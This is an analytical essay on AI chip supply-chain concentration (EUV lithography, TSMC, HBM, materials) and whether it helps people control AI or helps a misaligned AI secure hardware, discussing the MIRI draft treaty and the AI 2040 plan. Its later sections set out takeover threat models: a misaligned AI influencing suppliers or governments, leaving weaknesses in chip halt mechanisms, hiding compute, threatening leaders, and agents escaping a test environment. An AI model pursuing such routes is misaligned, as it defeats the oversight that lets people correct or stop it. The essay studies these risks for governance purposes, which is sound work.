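# Whether reliance on a few chip suppliers strengthens human control over AI or gives a misaligned AI fewer targets

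## How AI chips are made and which steps depend on one or a few firms

Nearly all advanced AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems, depend on the same few companies. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and a few other firms supply memory, optics and materials. Some people think this would let humans cut off the chip supply of a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. Others think it means such an AI would need to influence or infiltrate only a few firms and governments to secure its hardware. A third group doubts that new chips would matter much.

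*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, partly because a few firms dominate chip design, lithography and fabrication. But some of these firms would be much harder to replace than others. If a supplier stopped work, customers might need anywhere from a year to a decade to replace it, depending on the supplier. The time a substitute would need therefore matters at least as much as market share. Below, "sole supplier" means a firm with no substitute that could take over its step within a few years.

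### Design and wafers

An AI chip begins as a design, usually Nvidia's. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper with figures as of July 2026, puts one firm's share of AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, at about 86 percent. Nvidia owns no factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC to be made. Nvidia's design work is still probably one of the easier steps to replace, because Google, Amazon and AMD also design accelerators. A large buyer cut off from Nvidia would face perhaps a year or two of rewriting software and waiting for other chips. Most of those chips also come from TSMC, however.

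Every chip designer relies on electronic design automation software to lay out billions of transistors and check that the design will work. Three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) hold 74 percent of that market. The software has to match a particular factory's manufacturing process, so a new software supplier would have to work with a chipmaker for years before anyone trusted it with an advanced design.

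A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of extremely pure silicon 300 millimetres across, with room for around sixty of the largest AI chips. Akimitsu estimates that five firms supply 90 percent of wafers. Their wafers are nearly interchangeable once a chipmaker has tested them, so losing one firm would be more likely to cause a shortage than to stop production.

### How an EUV machine works, and why one firm sells it

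A chipmaker builds up the transistors and wiring in dozens of layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, wash away part of the resist, and then etch or fill the exposed areas. The finest line the projection can print is roughly

$$d = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and $k_1$ is a factor that engineers have pushed down to about 0.3. The older method, DUV lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an $NA$ of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nanometres. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres. With an $NA$ of 0.33 it gets down to about 12.

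ASML's machine makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from tin, because no ordinary lamp or laser produces it at useful power. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about a quarter the width of a human hair, through a vacuum chamber at a rate of about 50,000 a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A second, far stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma many times hotter than the surface of the Sun. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects.

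Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the light travels through a vacuum and is focused by mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror is a stack of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light that hits it. After eleven reflections, $0.7^{11}$ or about 2 percent of the light is left, which is why the laser has to be so powerful. Along the way the light bounces off the mask, a mirror patterned with the design of one layer of the chip. Further mirrors shrink the image fourfold and project it onto the wafer, while the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, synchronized to within about a nanometre. The machine repeats this for every field on the wafer and processes well over a hundred wafers an hour.

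ASML buys two of the hardest parts to make from other companies, and has no second source for either. Zeiss, at Oberkochen in southern Germany, polishes the mirrors. If one of them were as big as Germany, its tallest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. Zeiss also had to develop instruments that could measure such small errors. Trumpf, near Stuttgart, builds the carbon dioxide laser that hits the tin. Zeiss has no other customer for its EUV optics, and ASML paid about €1 billion for 24.9 percent of Zeiss's semiconductor business in a deal announced in 2016.

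ASML's monopoly results more from the cost and time of developing EUV machines than from any single secret. Nikon and Canon, its rivals in older machines, gave up on EUV before it worked. ASML shipped prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began volume production with EUV only around 2019, after Intel, TSMC and Samsung had invested in ASML to keep the work going. ASML sells a few dozen of the machines a year, at around $200 million or more each, to about half a dozen customers. A second entrant would therefore have trouble earning back its investment even if its machine worked.

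A determined rival could copy known solutions, so it would need less time than ASML took. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The official target was 2028, while people close to the project expected 2030. That project has state money and former ASML staff. A rival starting from nothing might need about ten years, but this is only a guess.

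The monopoly covers EUV machines, but some advanced chips can be made without them. With DUV machines, which Nikon also sells, a chipmaker can expose the same layer several times with shifted patterns to print finer lines than one exposure allows. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made fairly advanced processors this way. The extra exposures cost money and ruin more chips, so DUV is a poor substitute for EUV at the newest generations but a usable one a few generations behind.

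### Fabrication, memory and packaging

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The market research firm TrendForce put its share of foundry revenue at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for SMIC, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Lahiri's *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026) reports that another tracker, Counterpoint Research, put TSMC's share at 75 percent for the third quarter. Both figures include old and simple chips, so they understate TSMC's share of production on the processes that AI chips use.

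Samsung is the obvious alternative to TSMC, but its foundry share has halved in about three years, from 12.4 percent at the start of 2023, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026). Samsung and Intel both run leading-edge lines, but a designer who moved to either would have to rework the chip for a different process, which takes a year or more. Neither firm has the spare capacity to absorb TSMC's orders. TSMC's own lines for the two generations that AI servers mostly use, called 3 and 5 nanometres (names more than measurements), were full in the second quarter.

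Adding chipmaking capacity is slow, even for TSMC. The company announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020. Commercial production began there in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій* (2026). This took four and a half years, although TSMC already had the manufacturing process, customers and trained engineers. An outsider would need longer, and TSMC clearly meets the definition of a sole supplier for the newest chips.

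High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, close enough to feed it data as fast as it can use them. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities, and their market shares shift quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose twelve percentage points to 33 percent, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026). Over the same quarter, SK hynix's share fell from 58 to 50 percent and Micron's slipped to 18 percent (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, 2026). The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Prices may account for some of the movement in revenue shares, but buyers evidently do move between the three.

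A fourth maker of HBM is harder to find. The natural candidate is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of China, because it already makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and HBM is stacked DRAM. CXMT held 9 percent of the DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), and Counterpoint expected that share to fall once the Korean firms began shipping their newest HBM. Even the three established makers cannot expand quickly. A Counterpoint analyst expected the major new memory factories to start production only in 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). If one of the three stopped, the other two could cover part of the gap at once and the rest over two years or more.

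Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working chip. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), both sit on a thin slice of silicon with wiring too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Akimitsu, using TrendForce's figures for 2025, puts TSMC's share of this step at 90 percent. Chip designers do depend on TSMC here, but less than that share would imply, because CoWoS is TSMC's own product name. Intel and Samsung sell packaging methods that do the same job, and specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor already do parts of the work. Packaging also needs less specialized machinery than fabrication. A designer could probably move a chip to another packager in one to three years, though again everyone else would want the same production lines.

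The finished package goes onto a board, into a server and then into a data centre. Making the wafer takes about three months and packaging adds some weeks, so chips already in production would keep arriving for a while after a supplier at the start of the chain stopped. Many firms can assemble servers. The data centre business is also fairly open for this industry, with the three largest cloud companies holding 63 percent of the market.

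### What the concentration index measures

Akimitsu put these steps on one scale with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. Take each supplier's share of the market, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

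| Step | Index | Equal-sized firms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tools | 2,030 | 4.9 | Three firms with 74% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | 2025 shares; those for the second quarter of 2026 give about 3,900 |
| Contract chipmaking | about 5,350 | 1.9 | Calculated here from TrendForce's shares for the second quarter of 2026; Akimitsu gives no index |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC with 90% |
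| EUV machines | about 10,000 | 1 | ASML alone |

Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source names and treats the rest of the market as if it were split among many tiny suppliers, so the scores are lower bounds. The packaging score, for instance, is 0.9 squared times 10,000, or 8,100. Because the EUV market is defined as EUV machines alone, its score has to be 10,000 if only ASML sells them.

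That definition matters more than the arithmetic. Akimitsu argues that buyers have no substitute for any of the layers, and this is true of EUV machines at the newest generations. The score would be lower for "machines that can print a fairly advanced chip", because DUV machines would count. The index also doesn't measure how long a new supplier would need to get started. HBM scores well below packaging, yet a new HBM maker would probably need longer than a new packager.

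Akimitsu also shows that if an input accounts for a share $\theta$ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about $\theta$ percent. For most chip materials $\theta$ is close to zero, so a price increase barely hurts the buyer. The suppliers' power comes mostly from being able to stop shipping, which can halt production.

### Materials

Photoresist for advanced chips comes mainly from four Japanese companies: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm. Industry estimates usually give Japanese firms about 90 percent of the market, and a larger share for EUV photoresist. None is a sole supplier, but chipmakers tune a process to a particular resist, and changing brands can take a year of testing.

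Mask blanks are the coated plates onto which a mask maker writes the pattern for one layer of a chip. Two Japanese firms, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all the blanks for EUV lithography, and Hoya's share is often estimated at about three quarters. A blank must be almost free of defects because the lithography machine would print any flaw on every chip. A third supplier would probably need several years to become established, which makes this one of the tighter bottlenecks in the supply chain and one of the least discussed.

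High-purity quartz gets more attention than it deserves. Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and the quartz for the inner lining comes largely from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Estimates of the area's share range from 70 to 90 percent. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the area and stopped both of the companies that mine there. Production restarted within weeks, and no chip shortage followed because crucible and wafer makers held stocks. That short stoppage doesn't show what a year-long closure would do. But chipmaking needs only modest tonnages of quartz, and manufacturers can make synthetic quartz at a higher price, so a long closure would most likely cause an expensive disruption followed by a recovery.

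Gallium has the highest score of any mineral in Akimitsu's paper, 9,804, because China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply. But the processor in an AI chip is silicon, and gallium goes mainly into power electronics and the lasers in optical links, so a cutoff would mainly affect those components rather than the processor. Geology also doesn't explain China's share. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore-processing streams could yield five times current output if refiners installed the equipment to recover it.

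### Why the machines need constant servicing

Chipmaking machines wear out, and EUV machines wear out quickly. Each exploding droplet throws tin debris onto the collector mirror. Hydrogen gas carries most of it away, but the mirror still dulls and engineers have to replace it. Droplet generators clog or run dry, and the laser's own optics degrade. The machine also drifts, so engineers continually recalibrate it to keep each layer aligned with the last to within about a nanometre. They do this with software that ASML writes and updates.

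ASML keeps engineers stationed at its customers' factories and parts in warehouses nearby. In 2024 it earned about €6.5 billion from servicing and upgrades, compared with €21.8 billion from new machines. Large chipmakers do much of the routine maintenance themselves, but they cannot make the replacement parts. The same is true of the machines that etch wafers, deposit material on them and inspect them, most of which come from a few American and Japanese firms. Five companies, including ASML, hold 70 percent of the market for wafer-making equipment. Suppliers therefore keep some control over the machines they have already sold. If a factory lost servicing, its output would fall well before the last machine stopped.

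### One firm, one site, one government

People often say that a step depends on "one" supplier without specifying whether they mean one firm, one site or one government. If one firm supplies the step, one set of managers decides who gets the product, and one organisation's staff and computer systems hold the know-how. If all production is at one site, a fire, an earthquake or a missile could stop output, whoever owns the plant. If one government has legal power over all the producers, it can order them to sell or to stop, however many there are.

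A production step can involve many firms and plants and still depend mostly on one government. Several firms make photoresist at many plants, but most of them are Japanese. When Japan began to require individual licences for EUV photoresist exports to South Korea in July 2019, that one decision applied to every Japanese maker at once. The state gained more control over one of them, JSR, when a government-backed fund bought it in 2024. By contrast, the high-purity quartz from Spruce Pine is mined by only two companies, both in the same small town.

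Measured concentration can change a good deal when market shares are grouped by country instead of by firm. The HBM shares for the second quarter of 2026 give a concentration index of about 3,900 by firm, but about 7,200 by the companies' home countries, with SK hynix and Samsung counted as South Korea and Micron as the United States. The country figure also depends on whether production is assigned by headquarters or by plant location, because Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Governments have power over both the plants on their territory and the companies with headquarters there.

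TSMC has many sites, but most of its capacity at the 3 and 5 nanometre generations is in Taiwan, much of it in a single complex at Tainan. Akimitsu cites the widely quoted figure that Taiwan does 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication, but the figure comes from a 2021 source, published before TSMC's Arizona plant opened. Lahiri notes that the plant now makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Taiwan's share has probably fallen, though it is still most of the total. The United States has legal power over the Arizona plant, while Taiwan has legal power over the company as a whole.

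More than one government can restrict sales of EUV machines, even though only ASML makes them and it assembles them in one Dutch town, Veldhoven. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. The United States can also restrict them, because the light source comes from a subsidiary in San Diego and American export rules reach some foreign products that contain American technology. Germany could in principle do the same by withholding the German-made mirrors or laser.

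## The case that few suppliers strengthen human control

People who see the small number of suppliers as a safeguard mostly build on Sastry and colleagues' argument for compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power suits this purpose because outsiders can detect it, its holder can keep others from using it, anyone can measure it, and a concentrated industry produces it. They compared it on these properties with the other inputs to AI and with the finished model.

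| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Sastry and colleagues had mainly governments, companies and criminals in mind. They considered trained models hard to detect and measure, which matters more when the party to control is an AI, because a misaligned AI is itself a trained model. A person can copy a model to another machine in hours, and a capable enough model might do it unaided, but neither can copy a chip. So the case for working through the suppliers is that people should watch the supply of chips, and withhold them if necessary, because the AI needs chips and cannot duplicate them.

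### How the four properties apply to an AI

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips, with cooling and a power supply to match. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Even an AI that hid its plans would struggle to hide a building that draws as much electricity as a town. Small-scale use is much harder to detect, because one copy of a model can run on a few chips, and Sastry and colleagues concede that regulators could hardly find every machine running one. Detectability therefore helps against an AI that wants to train a successor or run a million copies of itself, but does little against a single copy on a rented server.

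Excludability means that whoever physically holds a chip decides who uses it, if necessary by unplugging it. One user's computation also reduces the capacity left for others, so an intruder leaves traces in energy and usage records. Sastry and colleagues expected owners to expel hackers easily after detecting them, which seems right for human hackers. But if a misaligned AI also ran the monitoring software or had help from some of the staff, the main difficulty would be detecting it.

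Quantifiability gives a ceiling. If the chips an AI can reach perform $C$ operations a second, and one copy of the AI needs $c$ operations a second to run at full speed, the number of copies running at once is at most

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

People can work out this ceiling from shipping records and data sheets, without relying on what the AI says or how it behaves in tests. Most other evidence about whether an AI is safe depends on its behaviour. The ceiling rises whenever programmers, or the AI, find a way to lower $c$, so somebody has to keep re-estimating it.

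Concentration makes the other three properties usable, because inspectors can start by counting chips at a few factories instead of searching the world for them. It also makes it hard to get around the suppliers by stealing their designs. An AI that stole all of ASML's drawings would still lack the mirrors, the clean rooms and the people who maintain the machines. It might replace these faster than a human rival could, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much faster.

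Sastry and colleagues also wrote that future models might pursue goals nobody intended and spread through networks like a worm, possibly from inside the company that built them and before any release. They wanted regulators to monitor development as well as deployment, because deployment rules would come too late to prevent this. Chips were the input regulators could most easily monitor.

### What control of supply allows

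The bluntest measure is to cap the growth of computing power by limiting chip output. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by scientific advisers to the United Nations, reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which is about a millionfold increase. Developers needed a steady supply of new and better chips to sustain that growth, so limiting the output of a few advanced factories would slow further growth even if buyers wanted more chips.

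Governments could also record where every chip goes. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register that would follow each chip from the factory through sale, resale and installation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of checking such a register. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, they could verify each chip's location remotely, but this would require extra technology on the chip.

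The remote method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the challenge must come from a chip less than 500 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat by adding delay can only make the chip seem farther away.

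Location monitoring is the mildest feature that governments could require. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on the connections between chips, which would stop buyers from joining small lots into a large training cluster. They also discuss controls that would let a risky training run start only if several parties agreed, and others that would let an authority restrict chips remotely. Because Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, a change to its designs would reach most new chips, but most chips already in use would lack the feature.

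Even mild versions of these features are politically difficult. The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would make companies verify that advanced chips stay in authorised places. Nvidia has answered with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill requires none of these and expressly rules out being read as requiring a kill switch. The reply is fair, but it also means that the bill would give nobody the power to stop a misaligned AI's chips.

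The last measure is to refuse supply. Firms or governments could withhold chips, machines, materials or servicing. Refusing a single operator would do little economic harm, but they would need to know which operator to refuse. Refusing everyone would avoid that problem but hurt every business that depends on new chips. Withholding servicing would also reduce the output of factories that already have their machines. All this assumes that governments can hold to such a decision, which can be tested against the record of export controls.

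### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on these powers. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

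The draft prohibits training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the arithmetic involved, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. These limits are low enough that, at half their rated speed, a thousand Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would reach $10^{24}$ in a little over three weeks, and eight would reach $10^{22}$ in about a month. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the ban would have covered it.

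Enforcement depends heavily on Article VI, which covers chip production and puts newly made AI chips under monitoring so that nobody can smuggle them out of the system after they leave the factory. The neighbouring articles require members to gather their AI chips into declared sites called Covered Chip Clusters, where inspectors check how members are using them. Members must also withhold AI chips, and the specialised equipment for making them, from countries that have not joined.

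A member of the team explained in a post for MIRI that this could work even if some countries refused to sign, because there are so few suppliers. If China, the United States and their close allies joined, the post says, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Many of the dangers from outsiders would be "moot if they simply don't have the chips". The chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or go out of date, so the monitored share of the world's AI hardware would rise without anyone seizing any.

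A non-member that still came close to building superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. Members could leave, but they would have to help neutralise their own chip clusters over twelve months.

This argument is strong for nearly every country except China. SMIC already makes fairly advanced chips without EUV machines, so a coalition that left China out would face a second supply chain it did not control. Scher and colleagues want China in the coalition from the start, but admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They also expect the advantage to fade, because a longer delay makes the supply chain's bottlenecks more likely to loosen.

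Every provision in the draft restrains people and states. The draft protects against a misaligned AI mainly by banning anyone from building a sufficiently powerful one, and inspectors can check compliance with that ban because there are few chip suppliers.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want AI development to continue, but slowly and in the open. Their *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict that it will happen.

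Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, thinks that "establishing control over the chip supply is easy" because the few companies and factories involved are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Under the plan, the two governments would tell the factories to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors would watch the factories to make sure they did.

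Existing chips are harder to track, but most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and the governments could trace many of the rest through Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 percent. They would then move nearly all of these chips into licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side could inspect the other's. Equipment to monitor what the chips were doing would take a year or two to develop.

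The cost of verification looks small compared with the industry. 80,000 Hours' summary of a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the added cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives some independent support, concluding under deliberately pessimistic assumptions that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

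The project's supplement on covert work, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforced the deal competently. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. One author says the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

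Alexander writes that a hidden project of this kind would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. He also argues against relying on the deal for much longer than that, because arms control agreements tend to collapse and better algorithms and chips will eventually let people train dangerous models on hardware that a university could own. The plan therefore assumes that tracking will work for a decade or two, and aims to solve alignment in that time.

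That estimate is for a human project slowed by a shortage of chips. Outsiders would also be unable to inspect hidden chips if a misaligned AI took them over. If each copy of an AI needed 100 H100s, 1.5 million H100s could run 15,000 copies. Those copies would be a tiny share of the world's AI systems but still a large organisation.

Plan A lets computing power grow while holding back algorithms, partly because a covert project can learn of a new algorithm more easily than it can obtain chips. Tom Davidson, an AI forecaster, objects that this builds up "dry tinder", because the extra chips could speed up a race if the deal broke down. One of the plan's co-authors agrees that a version based on limiting computing power would be easier to enforce. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, guesses that heavy restrictions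 on chip supply would gain 15 to 30 years on their own in many circumstances, but gives no calculation. People who prefer this version rely on concentrated supply even more than Plan A does.

Other critics doubt the politics more than the tracking. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification doesn't settle which country keeps its lead. The terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would be most likely to reject. *AI 2040* itself gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

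### What supply control could do at each stage of a takeover

Control of supply is probably most effective before any AI attempts a takeover, when no hostile AI is trying to influence the suppliers. A cap on chip supply set then would limit the computing power available to any later misaligned AI. If total computing power doubles every year, seven-eighths of what will be running in three years has not been made yet. This is also the time to build in monitoring features, because they are hard to add to finished chips. But governments have the least reason to act at this stage, because the costs are certain and the danger is still in dispute.

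In the next stage, covert preparation, a misaligned AI too weak to act openly would want chips that nobody connected with it. It might rent them through shell companies or persuade someone to misdirect a shipment. A register would help, because the number of chips the factories had shipped would no longer match the number inspectors could find. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors with a credible concern could demand access within 24 hours. Suppliers could then refuse to sell to the suspect operator, with little effect on anyone else.

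The AI might do better to use the chips it was already running on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo cites the incident as a real case of loss of control. A perfect register of chip locations would probably have shown nothing wrong, since the agents did not need to move any chips. Catching that kind of preparation requires checks on what the chips are computing, and the people checking would need to understand the results at least as well as the AI did.

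Once an AI acted openly, cutting off one operator would do little, because the AI might already be working through many. Cutting off every operator would become easier to justify. Foundries could stop production, and ASML could withdraw its engineers and spare parts. If people still controlled the factories and shipping, deliveries of new chips would gradually stop over the following months. Existing chips would keep running, and whether the AI could outlast the cut-off would depend on how long they lasted.

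A halt function would act much faster. Plan A's chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either the American or the Chinese government stop them at any time, and cruder kill switches would serve until the software was ready. Because either government could act alone, an AI that wanted to keep its chips running would have to prevent both from acting. The same arrangement would also make a mistaken or malicious halt easier.

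Dependence on human factories for replacement chips might restrain an AI even if nobody refused it anything, because it would have a reason to avoid open conflict and perhaps to bargain. Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten includes preparing to trade with AIs that make progress towards escaping, instead of treating them purely as enemies. But a patient AI might behave well only until it could do without people. Humans would still gain time to discover the problem, though they could also mistake the AI's patience for good intentions.

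### The objection that control passes to a few people

Fewer people are needed to control fewer suppliers, and most of the criticism of Plan A concerns who those people would be. Proponents acknowledged this problem before the plan appeared. Sastry and colleagues listed concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they consider the risk smaller than on the current path.

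*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's computing power, but barely covers how they would decide what to allow. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising method that American regulators consider dangerous. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and shout at each other before eventually agreeing on a ban. The paper argues that countries sign agreements to get something better than this, and would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without a procedure for settling disputes.

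The critic's other main complaint is about surveillance. Governments would place optical taps on the data links to verify what the chips were doing, which would also make it technically simple to read what people sent to AI systems. If most of the economy ran on AI, this surveillance could cover nearly everything. The plan would allow some AI use in which companies keep no record of conversations, but it would cap fully protected use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide while allowing up to 100 billion with no such protection. It would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, so people could not avoid the monitored data centres by running an up-to-date model themselves.

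One of Plan A's authors replied that the critic was comparing it with an ideal rather than with the alternatives. The author argued that without a deal, fewer companies in fewer countries would control frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it, creating more opportunities for abuse. The author also said that Plan A would still work without the open-weight ban and with far more private use. As for decision procedures, the author thought that openness combined with the threat of mutual destruction of computing power was already an improvement on the present, and invited critics to propose something better.

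Alexander answers the surveillance charge in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the chip rules to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and be inspected but go unnoticed by most other people. He expects AI chips to be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories. He estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He also notes that the American government introduced rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, with little public objection.

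The comparison with medicines works for the register and the inspections. It works less well for a switch that can halt much of an economy, because the regulation of Xanax includes nothing similar. It also doesn't cover the taps, because pharmacy records show who bought a drug but not what the buyer says or thinks.

Plan A would also try to spread power by requiring companies to publish their research and giving smaller countries a share of computing power. It predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and drop the ones that spread it. One commenter on the critic's essay argues that the governments carrying out the plan would always find it rational to do so.

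"Always" is too strong, since governments do sometimes bind themselves, and each of these two would want the other to stay open. But the objection is serious, because governments would have to keep choosing to publish research and share computing power, while the registers and halt switches would go on working for whoever held them.

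## The case that few suppliers make capture easier for a misaligned AI

Whoever controls a supply chain with few suppliers can use it for their own ends, as with a register or a halt switch. If a misaligned AI gained influence over ASML, TSMC or the governments that direct them, the concentration that helps people withhold chips could help the AI keep the supply going. "Capture" below means this kind of effective influence over a supplier or its government. The AI would only need the firm's decisions about chips to match what it wanted. It could achieve this without owning the firm or revealing itself.

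The argument runs as follows:

1. A misaligned AI needs new chips, either to expand or to replace chips that fail.
2. It does not need to replace the people who make them. It only needs to keep them working.
3. Those people answer to a few company boards and governments.
4. So a few successes, at a handful of firms and ministries, would secure the AI's hardware.

No single work seems to make this whole case, but several people have argued parts of it. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AIs might hold power while still depending on human labour. The researcher Carl Shulman, in the podcast interview Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, described how people would keep building hardware for AIs they wrongly trusted. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, suggested that AIs could threaten political leaders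 and chief executives into cooperating. Applying these claims to chip suppliers is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, sees a concentrated chip supply chain as a safeguard and recommends keeping it that way. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including untracked hardware, better algorithms and lobbying by AI companies, but an AI gaining influence over a chip supplier is not among them.

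### What an AI could want from a supplier

Capture could serve three ends: continued supply, corrupted chips or exclusive supply.

Continued supply means that a supplier keeps delivering when people would otherwise have stopped it. Suppose testers found signs that a developer's AI had been deceiving them, and the Dutch government considered ordering ASML to stop servicing the machines that make the developer's chips. If the AI persuaded the government to wait for one more review, it would have achieved continued supply without anyone at ASML doing anything unusual.

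Corrupted chips leave the factory with a hidden flaw that serves the AI. If governments required every new accelerator to report its location and stop on command, an AI that helped design the accelerator might leave a weakness in the stop mechanism, so that the chip kept running when ordered to stop.

Exclusive supply means that the supplier serves the AI or its allies and turns others away. TSMC's most advanced lines are full, so it already has to decide who waits. If it gave most of its packaging capacity to one cloud company that a misaligned AI secretly ran, other developers would run short of chips, as would any government that wanted to run its own AI systems to find or resist the misaligned one. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, lists the powers this would use: firms can allocate scarce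 capacity, set licensing terms or decline to serve particular customers, and governments can restrict exports.

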